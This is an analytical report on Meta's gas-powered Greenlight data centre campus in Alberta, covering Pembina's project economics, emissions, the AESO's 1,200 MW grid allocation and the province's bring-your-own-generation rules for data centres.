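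The plant is expected to earn C$310 million a year, equal to about 7% of those 2026 earnings, which is a sizeable addition from one customer. After the land sale, Pembina's net cost is about C$2.1 billion, or 6.8 times the plant's expected yearly earnings, which is ordinary by the company's standards. In Pembina's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), on 31 July, chief financial officer Cameron Goldade said its new-build projects had historically cost six to eight times their yearly earnings. On these numbers, Meta is paying a normal price for a pipeline company's capital, with no obvious premium for speed.

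Pembina also expects to profit from the gas. The plant will burn about 150 million cubic feet a day, and the company earns fees for processing and moving gas and the liquids produced with it. Burrows told analysts that producers would need new markets for their gas as oil sands growth increased drilling for condensate, a light liquid used to thin heavy oil. He named data centres and liquefied natural gas exports as two such markets. By November he was describing "a powerful growth cycle across all hydrocarbons".

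Burrows runs a company that gains from almost any increase in western Canadian production, and Greenlight would contribute little to such an increase. Western Canada produces more than 18 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and Greenlight's first phase would use less than 1% of it. The Heartland Extraction Plant, which Pembina approved in the same period to strip liquids out of gas, can process 750 million cubic feet a day, five times Greenlight's consumption, according to RBN Energy (2026), an energy research firm. Many plants like Greenlight would be needed to change the market for Alberta gas. Argus Media put the first phase's use slightly higher, at 160 million cubic feet a day, and reported that a full build-out would double that amount.

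Pembina's shares closed at C$65.82 on 2 July, shortly before the company published its investment decision. They closed at C$68.42 on 8 July, the day of Meta's announcement, according to the price listed with Pembina (2026), a statement congratulating Meta. The gain of 4% added about C$1.5 billion in market value. Investors may have welcomed the deal, but The Logic had named Meta as the likely customer nine months earlier, and Pembina's shares also respond to oil and gas prices, so two closing prices are not enough to establish why the shares rose.

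Capital Power's shareholders had been less impressed by its earlier data centre agreement. The company's shares fell by as much as 6.23% during trading on the day in December 2025 when it announced the memorandum with the unnamed customer, The Logic reported.

### One contract or a lasting market

Before the owners committed to Greenlight, several market analysts already saw it as an opening for all of Alberta. John Mould of TD Cowen told Varcoe in June 2026 that the new regulations and the expected projects were pieces of a broader puzzle, adding, "We're getting there." Peters & Co., the Calgary investment firm, went further and predicted that the build-out would establish the province as "a legitimate market for hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the world's largest data centres. Both firms make money from investment in companies like these, so they would benefit from a string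 of large projects.

On the July call, analysts wanted to know whether Pembina could repeat the deal. Jeremy Tonet of JPMorgan said data centres elsewhere had tended to cluster around an initial site. Pembina executive Chris Scherman replied that customer interest remained high, including in clustering, and that the company had bought more land next to Greenlight. Theresa Chen of Barclays asked whether later phases would go faster. Scherman would not give a date, but pointed to the AESO's next round of grid allocations as a guide. The August 2025 application had put the start of construction on the second phase in the third quarter of 2027.

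Scherman told Praneeth Satish of Wells Fargo that Pembina would aim for the same long-term, fixed-fee arrangements in future phases. When Maurice Choy of RBC Capital Markets asked about plans beyond Greenlight, Scherman said Pembina would not build merchant plants for now, meaning plants that sell power into the market without a committed customer. Pembina is optimistic about Alberta, but it wants a company with very good credit to sign before it builds. Greenlight's owners did not build in anticipation of future demand, though Alberta's open market allows it.

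In BNN Bloomberg's *Meta deal positions Alberta as AI infrastructure hub* (2026), Capital Power's chief executive, Avik Dey, said he was "incredibly confident" that the grid could keep up with demand, because Alberta's market had attracted new privately funded plants for more than 20 years. His company sells electricity and would benefit from more large customers and from the higher prices they may cause. Dey also said that Capital Power was getting no incentives from the Alberta government for the deal.

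The money committed so far is evidence of confidence in Greenlight itself, a narrower conclusion than the commentary supports. Morgan Stanley's fund bought half of the project and agreed to finance half its remaining capital, which is stronger evidence than any remark on a call. But the plant already had a contracted customer, and OPTrust sold at the same time, though it keeps an indirect interest through Kineticor. A second Greenlight phase or another plant with a different buyer would be the first sign that investors see a market in Alberta. Pembina had announced neither by early December 2026.

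### Emissions and the case for a different mix

Burning natural gas releases about 50 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. Greenlight would use 6.6 gigajoules of gas per megawatt-hour, so it would emit about 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Running at its full 932 MW all year, the first phase would produce 8.2 million megawatt-hours and emit about 2.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 90% of full output, it would emit about 2.4 million tonnes. Alberta emits roughly 260 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so the first phase would add around 1%. All four units together would emit about twice as much as the first phase.

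This estimate counts emissions from the plant's stacks but leaves out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Meta has promised to buy renewable power elsewhere, but that would not reduce the stack emissions. However, the campus would still cause emissions if it drew all its power from Alberta's mostly gas-fired grid, and Greenlight will be more efficient than many of the plants the campus would otherwise rely on.

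At the emission rates in Hillson, the stacks of two units running continuously would also release about 810 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and up to 300 tonnes of fine particles a year. Both pollutants affect air quality near the plant, in an area that already has refineries and petrochemical works.

Greenlight's owners have mentioned carbon capture without committing to it. Argus reported that they chose Sturgeon County partly because it is near proposed carbon storage hubs, and Pembina lists transporting and storing the plant's emissions as a "potential" future opportunity. The C$4.6 billion budget does not list capture equipment.

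The Pembina Institute, a clean-energy think tank with no connection to Pembina Pipeline, called the plant a missed opportunity to use cheaper renewable power as the cost of gas-fired electricity rises sharply. David Pickup, who directs its electricity programme, told CP24 (*Green light for Greenlight*, 2026) that Alberta's rules for data centres "essentially exclude all options for generation other than gas-fired power". He accepted that Greenlight could not have run on renewables alone, but argued for combining them with gas to offset some of its costs and environmental effects.

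The backers cite reliability in response. Chris Ortega, who heads the Morgan Stanley fund in the Americas, called dispatchable power, which an operator can turn up or down on demand, "the foundation of the AI and cloud economy". That responds to a proposal to replace the gas plant, which Pickup did not make. Dey came closer to addressing Pickup's point when he said that gas alone would not power the campus, because the grid also carries wind and solar.

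Whether a mix of gas and renewable power would have been cheaper depends on which costs the renewables replace. Greenlight's electricity will cost Meta about C$93 per megawatt-hour for capacity and fuel, and power from a new wind farm could well be cheaper. But Meta would still need the gas plant on calm winter evenings, so it would still owe the capacity payment. Wind power would save it only the fuel, about C$13 per megawatt-hour with gas at C$2, plus some maintenance and any carbon charge. At that gas price, Pickup's argument is stronger on emissions than on cost. It would be stronger on cost too if gas became much more expensive, or if wind and batteries together had allowed the owners to build a smaller plant.

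A carbon charge or emissions limit could also change the calculation. Premier Danielle Smith said the investment would not have been possible without the November 2025 accord, in which Ottawa agreed to suspend its clean electricity regulations in Alberta. Smith had fought those regulations and has reason to credit the accord, but they clearly matter for a plant designed to run into the 2060s. A later federal government could bring back similar limits while Greenlight is still operating. In its announcement, Pembina said Meta would cover fuel and maintenance costs but did not say who would pay carbon costs.

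## The 1,200-megawatt limit on grid connections

Meta's 970 MW grid connection came from a one-time allocation that the AESO ran between June and November 2025. In June, 29 data centre projects wanted to draw a total of 16,229 MW from a grid whose record demand was then 12,384 MW. The AESO decided it could reliably supply 1,200 MW of new large load by 2028, about 7% of what the developers wanted.

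### How the queue outgrew the grid

Until early 2024, the AESO could assume that Alberta would have enough power for any new customer. Over five years, only 22 load projects totalling 1.2 GW had applied to connect, and power plant developers had applied to add 4 to 6 GW more than that, according to the slides for a June 2025 briefing, the AESO's *Large Load Integration Phase I* (2025). Then 44 load projects applied for 17 GW within 16 months, and proposed demand exceeded proposed supply by 6 GW.

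The AESO had always processed each connection application separately, which works when projects are small and rare. But when several developers each want hundreds of megawatts, every approval leaves less for the others, and the AESO could not promise firm service to all of them without knowing that enough power would be available.

New power plants were unlikely to be ready in time. On Energy, a website that covers the power industry, estimates that a plant able to run on demand takes five to seven years to build, while a data centre takes 18 to 36 months. Investors also had little reason to hurry, because the pool price had fallen by about 70% since 2023, according to Capital Power's Avik Dey in Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Alberta had plenty of power in most hours of the year, which kept prices low, but the AESO has to plan for the few coldest hours.

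Applications kept coming after the AESO announced the limit. By September 2025 it had 33 proposals for about 20.7 GW, according to *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power* (Potkins, 2026). RMA (2026), the association of Alberta's rural municipalities, put the October total above 21 GW. Connect CRE's *Alberta Needs More Electricity for Data Centres* reported that after the allocation, developers of another 37 projects were still seeking 19.4 GW and had proposed less than 5 GW of new generation alongside that demand. The total was similar in July 2026, at 19,565 MW.

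### How the AESO arrived at 1,200 MW

The AESO used subtraction to calculate how much extra load Alberta could carry at the peak of the 2027–28 winter without resorting to emergency measures, such as public appeals to save power or deliberate blackouts.

| Item | MW | What the AESO assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supply | 16,700 | Gas, hydro, biomass and storage, including mothballed plants and new ones that were certain enough, plus imports from British Columbia and Montana |
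| Outages | −2,000 | The recent average of planned and unplanned outages |
| Operating reserves | −750 | Capacity held back for emergencies |
| Winter peak | −12,750 | A 2024 forecast, plus any large loads that had signed contracts since, plus a safety margin |
| Room for new large loads | 1,200 | |

The AESO counted no wind or solar power. Alberta's demand peaks on winter evenings, after sunset, and extreme cold has usually come with little wind. The AESO also left out imports through the McNeill link to Saskatchewan because the equipment there is unreliable.

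The limit therefore reflects a shortage of generation, not of power lines, since Alberta had room on some of its lines. According to On Energy, the province had spare capacity because it retired about 6 GW of coal plants between 2019 and 2023 and added more than that in gas and renewables, while demand stayed flat for over a decade. The lines that had served the coal plants stayed in place. The 1,200 MW was largely left over from that transition, which Alberta can't repeat.

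The 1,200 MW limit is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest change in any of them can move it substantially. If outages came to 3,000 MW instead of 2,000 MW, there would be room for only 200 MW. If the AESO had counted on 500 MW of wind, there would be room for 1,700 MW. The AESO described its scenario as reasonable and conservative, which is fair for wind and solar. Its outage figure is less cautious because it is an average, and several generators failed during a cold snap in January 2024. The AESO accepts that conditions could be worse than it modelled, in which case it would use its emergency procedures.

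In November 2025 the AESO formed a working group to help design the next set of rules, with members including Capital Power, TransAlta and Kineticor. At the group's request, the AESO's chief engineer took questions on 10 December about the method, inputs and assumptions behind the limit, according to the AESO's *Stakeholder Updates* (2026). The updates mention no change to the limit.

The next day, Alberta's load reached a record 12,785 MW. That was 35 MW above the peak, including a safety margin, that the AESO had assumed for a winter two years later. The excess is small, but the calculation did not allow for the two years of growth still to come. New plants may make up the difference, and the AESO had said the limit could change with its assumptions.

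Meta's campus will depend most on the grid in the winters of 2028–29 and 2029–30, before Greenlight starts up, but the June 2025 calculation does not cover either winter.

### Who could apply

The AESO had to divide the 1,200 MW among developers who wanted far more. It considered only sites of at least 75 MW that had requested power for 2027 or 2028. Each project also had to have reached the stage at which the AESO studies its effects on the grid, and it had to be small enough not to require new transmission lines. *Large Load Integration on Alberta's Electricity Grid* (Ignasiak, Munro and colleagues, 2025) counts 15 projects that met these conditions.

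Those developers had until 30 June 2025, less than four weeks, to show they were ready. They needed a letter from the municipality supporting the project and confirming that zoning and permits were in place or on track, and studies showing that the existing lines could carry the load. They also had to post financial security of about C$14 million per 100 MW.

Most of the security covered a charge called a payment in lieu of notice, which a customer with a grid contract owes if it cancels, delays or reduces the contract with less than five years' warning. The AESO does not normally collect security for it when a customer signs, as Ignasiak and colleagues point out, but this time it wanted proof that developers had money and meant to build.

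Developers had to post security only for the share they were likely to receive, which made the requirement easier to meet. At C$14 million per 100 MW, the whole 1,200 MW required about C$168 million. A developer who wanted 1,500 MW but could expect 375 MW had to post about C$53 million, a large sum for a speculator but small compared with the cost of a data centre.

In a September update, the AESO (2025) reported that 15 projects from five developers, with a combined 4,800 MW, had qualified. The rules on timing and progress had thus cut the field roughly in half, and all 15 projects still eligible appear to have met the requirements for money and local support.

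### How two projects got all of it

The AESO shared out the limit in proportion to what each developer had qualified:

developer's share = 1,200 MW × (developer's qualified MW ÷ all qualified MW)

Requests totalling 4,800 MW qualified, so each developer was entitled to a quarter of what it requested. Capital Power had proposed a data centre of up to 1,500 MW beside its Genesee plant. A quarter of that is 375 MW, the same amount of capacity that Dey told analysts his company had decided not to use. On Energy reports that Greenlight's developers had requested about 1,800 MW and TransAlta about 395 MW at its Keephills plant, west of Edmonton. The table shows what each would have received if its full request had qualified.

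| Project | Requested (MW) | A quarter of the request (MW) | Final contract (MW) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenlight, for Meta | About 1,800 | 450 | 970 | 81% |
| Keephills | About 395 | 99 | 230 | 19% |
| Genesee | Up to 1,500 | 375 | 0 | 0% |

Greenlight and Keephills both finished with more than twice their proportional share. Developers could gain megawatts in two ways. If one declined its offer, the AESO offered those megawatts to the rest, again in proportion. The AESO also agreed to the developers' request to trade their initial shares with each other. Pembina attributes Greenlight's allocation to the AESO's process and to "subsequent commercial efforts", which suggests that Pembina made a deal with at least one other developer. Pembina did not identify a seller or a price in its announcement.

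Developers were originally due to sign contracts by 4 August. The AESO extended the deadline to October so that they could take part in the province's consultation on its new data centre levy and work out how it would affect their costs. By September, two developers with three projects held the whole 1,200 MW. The allocation ended in early November with two contracts, for 970 MW and 230 MW, which the AESO's *Large Load Projects* lists as final.

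Five developers met the bar, according to the AESO's figures, but three ended up with nothing because they declined their share or traded it away. On Energy concludes that the process worked as intended, but its claim that only the other two projects "met the bar" contradicts those figures. Capital Power's *Proposed Genesee Data Centre Project Update* (2025) more accurately states that two projects "elected to proceed".

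### What the contract gives Meta

The grid contract commits the AESO to serve up to 970 MW of load at the campus. Greenlight's developers won the allocation, and their customer then signed the contract. The rules allowed this because a developer could transfer its contract to another company, but not to another location, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Alberta Faces a Surge in AI Data Centre Power Demand* (2025). Anyone who wanted Greenlight's allocation had to build on its site, which gave its owners considerable bargaining power when they sold the land.

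At the AESO's rate, security for 970 MW would be about C$136 million, roughly 1% of what Meta plans to spend on the campus. In return, Meta can open its data centre before its power plant is built. Later applicants cannot get the same terms. Under draft rules that Potkins described in June 2026, developers who commit to building their own generation may use a shared pool of 1.6 GW of grid power for up to three years, and the AESO can interrupt that supply when the province runs short of power. Meta's contract has no time limit and does not depend on Greenlight being finished.

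The advantage applies only to the first 970 MW. The AESO will treat any additional request from the same site under its newer rules, so Meta has no reserved place on the grid for an expansion to 1.8 GW.

Even firm service may not fully protect Meta from power cuts. Lawson Lundell notes that, under Alberta's 2026 regulation, the AESO may cut power to large data centres before other customers during a shortage. At 970 MW, Meta's is certainly large, but CTV News reported in *Alberta government proposes levy on AI data centres* that the law behind the regulation would apply to future projects, and that the AESO had approved the earlier ones with the grid's existing capacity in mind. Meta may therefore be exempt, which matters most before Greenlight opens.

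### Whether the limit drove investors away

Capital Power objected as soon as the AESO announced the limit. It expected less than 250 MW for its 1,500 MW Genesee project, and its executive Pauline McLean said of the largest technology companies, "We simply will not attract those customers" (Stockwatch's *Globe says Capital Power sees Alberta missing out on AI* (2025)). In the Business Council of Canada's *The AESO’s approach to data centre development*, the company argued that dividing so little power among as many as 15 projects would leave each too small for companies that build gigawatt-scale data centres. It added that Genesee's demand would grow over several years, giving power companies time to build new plants.

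CJME reported that four First Nations chiefs made much the same argument in an open letter to the premier that month. They wrote that companies such as Meta and Amazon would take the limit as a sign that Alberta was not ready for them, and warned that it would strand "shovel-ready proposals". At least one of the four nations was considering an ownership stake in a data centre. The utilities minister's press secretary replied that the limit was a short-term measure and should not be seen as a cap.

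Carson Kearl of Enverus disagreed with the critics. Ciona's *Temporary Alberta grid limit unlikely to dampen data centre investment, analyst says* reports his calculation that 1,200 MW could still support up to C$130 billion of investment. That total, which includes imported chips, is based on an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive of US$60 billion to US$80 billion per gigawatt. Kearl also noted that developers could bring their own power.

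The critics were right that a strict proportional split would have suited nobody. A 450 MW connection would have covered less than half of Meta's first gigawatt. But developers traded their shares, and because small shares were worth more to a developer who could combine them, the megawatts ended up in one large block. One of the companies the chiefs expected to lose now has most of the 1,200 MW. The AESO deserves some credit for allowing the trades, which were the developers' idea.

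Capital Power also stayed in Alberta. It postponed its open houses at Genesee, moved the project to the AESO's next phase and joined the working group on the new rules. Dey had told analysts that the company would sell electricity to other companies' data centres instead, and in July 2026 it signed its 250 MW contract with Meta. It has kept the option of a data centre at Genesee. This is good for Capital Power's shareholders, but Alberta has one gigawatt-scale campus under construction when it might have had two.

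The evidence that the process selected serious projects is mixed. Greenlight went ahead with a customer, a plant and lenders. Keephills won 230 MW before TransAlta had a binding agreement with anyone to build there, and the company's later memorandum of understanding still depended on final contracts. Genesee passed the same tests but got no capacity. The AESO selected for projects that were far enough along in 2025 and whose owners would accept the share on offer or could enlarge it. Those criteria overlap with seriousness, but they excluded any project that wanted power in 2029, however well financed.

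The queue's continued growth is weak evidence that the limit did not deter investors, because applying is cheap. Any companies that went to Texas because of the limit would also not appear in the queue. RMA takes a reasonable middle position. It says the limit slowed or disrupted projects whose developers had relied partly on the government's description of Alberta as "investment ready", but that without the limit the province would have risked severe disruptions to its power supply.

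The limit's more definite effect was delay. Once the 1,200 MW was allocated, the AESO would finish studying a new project's connection and then put the project on hold. In November 2025, Snyder (2025) reported in *TransAlta secures access to Alberta's grid under AI data-centre plan* that the remaining developers would have to build entirely off the grid, without even backup power from it, until someone added new generation. In April 2026 the AESO posted part of a draft process that would give these developers another way onto the grid, and in June it posted the draft rules for temporary grid power.

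## The rules that make data centres bring their own power

Developers who missed out on the first 1,200 MW can still apply to connect to Alberta's grid, but they will generally have to add as much generation as their data centres use. The province calls this policy "bring your own generation" (BYOG). It became law in June 2026 through the Data Centre Regulation, which leaves the AESO to work out how to handle applications. The AESO still had only a draft process that autumn and appears to have accepted no applications under it by early December.

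### From Bill 8 to the draft process

In late 2025, developers had proposed only about a fifth of the generation their data centres would need, according to The Logic's *Alberta doesn't have the electricity to power its AI data dreams*. Most were counting on power plants that someone else would own.

The government responded with Bill 8, the Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2025, which became law on 11 December 2025. The bill contains few rules for data centres and mostly gives the utilities minister the power to write them, as Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development*. The minister can control grid access, sort data centres into classes and make them cut their electricity use. The AESO can also make its own rules for them.

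Bill 8 also supports a change in who pays for new power lines. The Government of Alberta's *Powering new pathways for data centres* says that data centres, not ratepayers, will pay for any transmission upgrades they need. Under this principle, called cost causation, the customer who makes an upgrade necessary pays for it, instead of the cost being spread across all customers' transmission charges.

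When the government introduced the bill, Nathan Neudorf, then the utilities minister, suggested that data centres might have to build more generation than they needed, to give the grid a reserve. The Regulation, issued on 9 June 2026, requires only that generation be at least equal to the data centre's maximum demand.

The AESO waited for the Regulation before releasing a full proposal for its own process. It presented the proposal on 24 June and took written comments until 13 July. The Regulation is binding, but the application fee, the scoring and the restriction to gas-fired plants come from the proposal, which the AESO can still change.

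### Which data centres count as large

The Regulation covers data centres that would draw 75 MW or more directly from the transmission system, whether they run AI, cloud services or cryptocurrency mining. The AESO can lower the threshold if grid reliability requires it. *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AESO had already noticed more applications just below 75 MW.

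To stop developers from splitting a project to stay under the threshold, the Regulation lets the AESO treat several requests as one data centre if the sites have a common owner, operate together, or sit on the same or adjacent land. Two 70 MW buildings side by side would normally count as one 140 MW data centre, unless the developer could show that they were physically, electrically, operationally and legally separate. A company could still spread smaller data centres around the province under different owners, but it would give up the main advantage of a large AI campus, which is that thousands of chips can work together.

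### Tethering a data centre to a power plant

Tethering formally links two applications to the AESO, one for a data centre and one for the generation meant to offset its demand. The two projects then go through the connection process together. The plant can be anywhere on Alberta's grid and supply the common pool rather than the data centre directly, provided it can reliably produce as much as the data centre's maximum demand. If the plant is late, scaled down or abandoned, the AESO can delay or cancel the data centre's application.

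A developer can tether a new plant, an expansion of an existing one, or an existing plant that the AESO has declared underutilized. Using an existing plant is quicker and cheaper, but it adds no new capacity to the province. The Pembina Institute's *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026), the think tank's response to the AESO's draft, warns that Alberta may soon need its underused plants to meet growing demand, and that committing them to data centres could push prices up. Some capacity could also be counted twice, because the AESO included some mothballed plants in the firm supply behind its 1,200 MW limit. If a developer later tethered one of them, the same megawatts would support two sets of data centres.

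The AESO must give tethered data centres priority over untethered ones. Kennedy and colleagues expect most active developers to tether for this reason. If nearly all of them do, the priority will give them little advantage over one another.

The AESO also cannot give a data centre grid service before its tethered plant has grid service, unless the data centre qualifies for temporary power. The data centre's approved demand cannot exceed the plant's capacity. The developer of an 800 MW data centre with two 400 MW generating units could therefore open half of it with the first unit, but would have to wait for the second before opening the rest.

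### Readiness and the application fee

The AESO's draft tests whether projects are ready to build. Every applicant needs control of a site, confirmation of municipal zoning and a basic electrical design. The AESO then scores projects on factors such as the developer's credit rating and experience, and whether it has ordered equipment and secured gas for the plant and fibre optic capacity for the data centre. This scoring favours companies like Pembina and Capital Power over a small developer with an option on some land and no customer.

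A data centre developer also pays C$15,000 for each megawatt of grid capacity before the AESO studies how the project would affect power flows. The AESO refunds the money when the developer signs a grid contract, so one that withdraws earlier would presumably lose it. The fee is only about a ninth of the C$140,000 per megawatt the AESO required as security in 2025. It should discourage the most speculative requests, but much of the screening will depend on the scores.

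The AESO accepts applications for six weeks at the start of each round. It then settles the scope of each project, spends three to six months on connection studies and offers contracts. It plans to open a new intake about every nine months as long as demand exceeds generation. A developer who misses one round therefore faces a much shorter wait than under the one-time allocation of 2025, when no date was set for another.

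### Bridging

A gas plant usually takes longer to build than a data centre, so the generation-first rule alone could leave a finished data centre idle for years. Bridging addresses this by giving a tethered data centre temporary grid power for up to three years while its plant is being built. The AESO has proposed a combined limit of 1,600 MW across all bridged data centres.

The AESO had already allocated all the new load it thought the grid could reliably carry. It can offer another 1,600 MW because it can order bridged data centres to cut their demand in the few hours when supply is tight. John Mould of TD Cowen told Potkins that the bridging pool would probably be added to the 1,200 MW already allocated, for a total of 2,800 MW. MacPherson reported in *ICYMI* that the AESO accepts that bridging will raise electricity prices.

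A data centre can draw bridged power only after the AUC has approved all of its tethered generation. Potkins also reports that a project would get access to more of the pool as it reached milestones such as applying for approval of the plant, receiving that approval and starting construction. The AESO can suspend or end the service if the developer abandons the plant.

The three-year limit is tight. Greenlight received approval in June 2026 and is due to start up in the second half of 2030, at least four years later. A data centre that began using bridged power as soon as a plant like that was approved would reach the limit before the plant was ready. But data centres also take time to build. Meta expects to open its campus between mid-2028 and mid-2029, at most two and a half years before Greenlight is due to start up. A project on Meta's schedule would have stayed within the limit, with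 about six months to spare in the worst case.

Law firms describe the legal position of bridged projects differently. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate class of projects that have not yet paired with a power plant and rank behind tethered data centres for grid access. Kennedy and colleagues describe bridging as an option for data centres that are already tethered, which fits the AESO's requirement that the plant be approved first.

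### Who loses power first

If the AESO expects a shortage, bridged data centres must reduce their demand before anyone else on the grid. In a more severe shortage, every large data centre, even one whose tethered plant is running, must cut back before other customers such as homes, hospitals and factories.

This order weakens the case for building the plant elsewhere on the grid. A remote plant's output goes into the common pool, so the data centre that paid for it could lose power while the plant kept running for other customers. A plant on the same site should be able to keep supplying its data centre directly. But Alberta restricts companies that generate power for their own use. The Data Centre Regulation left those restrictions in place, and Bill 42 is meant to ease them through a new designation for self-supplied sites.

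Many data centre operators aim for "five nines" of reliability, meaning power is available 99.999% of the time. That allows about five minutes a year without power, and one order to cut demand could easily last longer. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that any operator with that target will probably need backup power. Slipp and colleagues note that developers will usually accept large capital costs but are reluctant to take on a material risk of losing power. They expect some developers to consider energy storage.

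### What the rules mean for Meta

Most of the new rules do not apply to Meta's first 970 MW because its grid contract dates from the 2025 allocation. Tethering, the fee, the readiness scores and bridging are conditions for new contracts.

If Meta expanded the campus from 1 GW to 1.8 GW and drew all the extra power from the grid, it would have to request another 800 MW under the new rules. The table compares that request with Meta's existing contract.

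| | First 970 MW | Another 800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Matching generation | Not required | At least 800 MW |
| Refundable fee | None | C$12 million |
| Grid power before the plant is ready | Firm, with no time limit | Interruptible, for up to three years |
| Share of the 1,600 MW bridging pool | None | Half, if Meta bridged all of it |
| AESO's technical requirements | Apply | Apply |
| Cut before ordinary customers in a severe shortage | Probably | Yes |

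The fee would be trivial for a company spending more than C$13 billion on the campus. The main expense would be the generation. Greenlight's owners already have the AUC's approval for a 932 MW second phase, which would cover the expansion and meet one of the main conditions for bridging. In their 2025 application, they planned to start construction in the third quarter of 2027. If the second phase took as long to build as the first, it would start up in late 2031 or early 2032, and bridging could supply the expansion from about late 2028. Other developers in Alberta would then have to share the remaining 800 MW of bridging.

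Meta might not need to ask for 800 MW. Once Greenlight's first phase is running, the plant and the existing grid contract will together provide up to 1,902 MW, enough for 1,800 MW of computing when everything works. If one of the plant's two units failed, the total would drop to 1,436 MW, and Meta would have to shut down about 364 MW of computing or find backup for it. If Meta were willing to do that occasionally, it could expand considerably without a larger grid contract.

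The AESO set out the technical requirements in a guide published on 12 June 2026. According to Slipp and colleagues, it covers all existing and future data centres of any size on the transmission system. The guide limits how quickly a data centre can change its demand and requires it to ride through brief disturbances. If a large campus switched to its own batteries at every dip in voltage, it would remove hundreds of megawatts of demand at once, which could turn a small fault into a serious one.

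Meta would probably also have to cut its power use before ordinary customers in a severe shortage, though this is less certain. The CTV News report suggesting that it might be exempt came more than six months before the Regulation. Kennedy and colleagues describe the duty to cut back as covering large data centres in general, as do Slipp and colleagues, and neither group mentions an exception for earlier contracts.

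### The dispute over gas-only generation

The Regulation allows a developer to tether any kind of generation or storage. The AESO's draft allows only gas-fired plants and excludes wind, solar, batteries and hybrids that combine them with gas. The AESO could therefore drop the restriction without a change in the law, and it has said it will review which plants qualify before each intake.

Its main reason is what it calls the "electrical island" test. Potkins explains that a plant must be able to supply its data centre even if the two were cut off from Alberta's grid. A wind farm would fail on a calm night, and most batteries would run down within hours, while a prairie cold snap can last for days. The AESO used similar reasoning in 2025, when it counted no wind or solar power towards meeting the winter peak.

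The Pembina Institute supports the BYOG policy but argues that the AESO should set a reliability standard and let any combination of generation, storage and flexible demand compete to meet it. It also argues that gas plants fail the AESO's own test. In 2025 Alberta's combined-cycle gas plants, the type being built at Greenlight, were available 85% of the time on average. Gas-fired steam plants were available 82% of the time and simple-cycle plants 62%. At the combined-cycle rate, an 800 MW plant would have 680 MW available on average, and its data centre would have to get the other 120 MW elsewhere.

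These figures show that a single gas plant would be a poor sole supply for a data centre cut off from the grid, but not that wind and solar would be better. Part of the 15% is maintenance, which owners can schedule for mild months, whereas they can't control whether the wind blows on a January evening. The Pembina Institute points out that gas plants produce less in hot weather, when data centres need the most cooling and solar panels do well. However, the AESO is most concerned about winter hours after dark.

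The case for allowing hybrids is stronger, because adding a battery or a wind farm does not make a gas plant less reliable. If the gas plant alone would have qualified, it is hard to justify excluding the combination on reliability grounds. A developer could probably tether the gas plant and build the wind farm separately, though. The restriction matters most to developers who want renewables, storage or flexible demand to replace some of the gas capacity.

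The rising cost of gas plants is a strong financial reason to want alternatives. Greenlight's construction cost of about C$4 billion is 2.6 times that of Cascade, a gas plant of nearly the same size that opened in Alberta about two years earlier. The Pembina Institute attributes most of the increase to turbine prices. Wind, solar and batteries could also supply some power while developers wait for turbines.

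The Institute's evidence that a mixed portfolio can be enough is weaker. It cites Google's plans for data centres in Texas and Minnesota, which combine wind, solar and storage but still include gas. It also cites a study by the Business Renewables Centre-Canada on hourly matching, in which a company buys renewable power produced in the same hours it uses electricity. Matching 70% of demand this way cost an average of 40% more than an ordinary renewable contract, which only has to balance over a year. The study suggests that companies can afford to use much more renewable power, but the remaining 30% of demand is likely to include the calm winter evenings for which the AESO wants gas.

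Flexible demand is the Institute's most persuasive alternative. If an 800 MW data centre could reliably cut 200 MW during a shortage, it would need only 600 MW of generation in those hours. At Greenlight's construction cost, avoiding 200 MW of gas capacity would save roughly C$860 million. The AESO would already rely on data centres to cut demand on command while they were bridged, so it could reasonably give some credit to any that agreed to do so permanently. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, is developing a service that connects large customers quickly if they agree to lose power first in an emergency.

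The AESO plans to consider flexible demand in a later stage of its programme. The Pembina Institute objects that this is too late, because flexibility affects how much generation a developer needs. A company that has already bought turbines for its full demand gains much less from being flexible.

The Institute also objects that, under the draft, the obligation to provide matching generation does not clearly continue once the data centre and the plant are both running. The plant could later close, run short of fuel or fail during shortages while the data centre kept its grid connection. This criticism would apply even if every plant burned gas. The Institute wants the data centre to maintain an equivalent contribution for as long as it benefits from the connection, using a replacement plant, storage or reduced demand if necessary. This seems the more important problem, because the policy's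 promise to other customers depends on the generation still being there in 10 or 20 years.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. The Pembina Institute campaigns for clean energy, while the AESO's working group included several owners and developers of gas plants and no company that mainly builds wind or solar. The critics also have fewer legal arguments than usual. The AUC normally considers whether the AESO's rules support a fair, efficient and openly competitive market, and the Institute's complaint that a gas-only rule restricts competition would fall under that test. But Slipp and colleagues report that the AUC must not apply the test to rules made under the Data Centre Regulation.

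### No sign of an intake by early December

The AESO has missed several of its own dates. In November 2025 it expected to release a proposal in January or February 2026, but the proposal came out in June. The AESO's comment form, *Large Load Integration Feedback June 26 to July 13 2026* (2026), gave August as the target for rolling out the final process. *Data Centre West 2026* (Lees and Kennedy, 2026) reports that in September the AESO postponed this to later in the fall, with a six-week intake to open shortly afterwards. By then, developers were asking for more than 20,600 MW.

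In early October the restriction to gas was still a proposal (Weisberg, 2026, *Power proposal for data centres limited to natural gas*). The AESO's web page for the process, *Phase 2A* (2026), lists no update after 8 September and no version newer than the June proposal. There is no public sign that an intake has opened.

If one opened in January 2027, it would close in mid-February, and the studies alone would take until at least mid-May. The first BYOG contracts would therefore be unlikely before the summer of 2027. The delay affects Greenlight too, since Pembina told analysts in July to look to the AESO's next round as a guide to the timing of later phases. Some delay was probably worthwhile if it let the AESO address the objections to its draft, because developers will plan power plants costing billions of dollars around the final version.

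### Data centres on local power lines

The June 2026 rules cover only data centres that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system. Smaller customers usually connect to the lower-voltage distribution lines that serve a town or district. The AESO's technical guide, *Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*, does not cover data centres on these lines. But distribution lines get most of their power from the transmission system, so a group of data centres connected to them can strain the province's supply as a single large one can.

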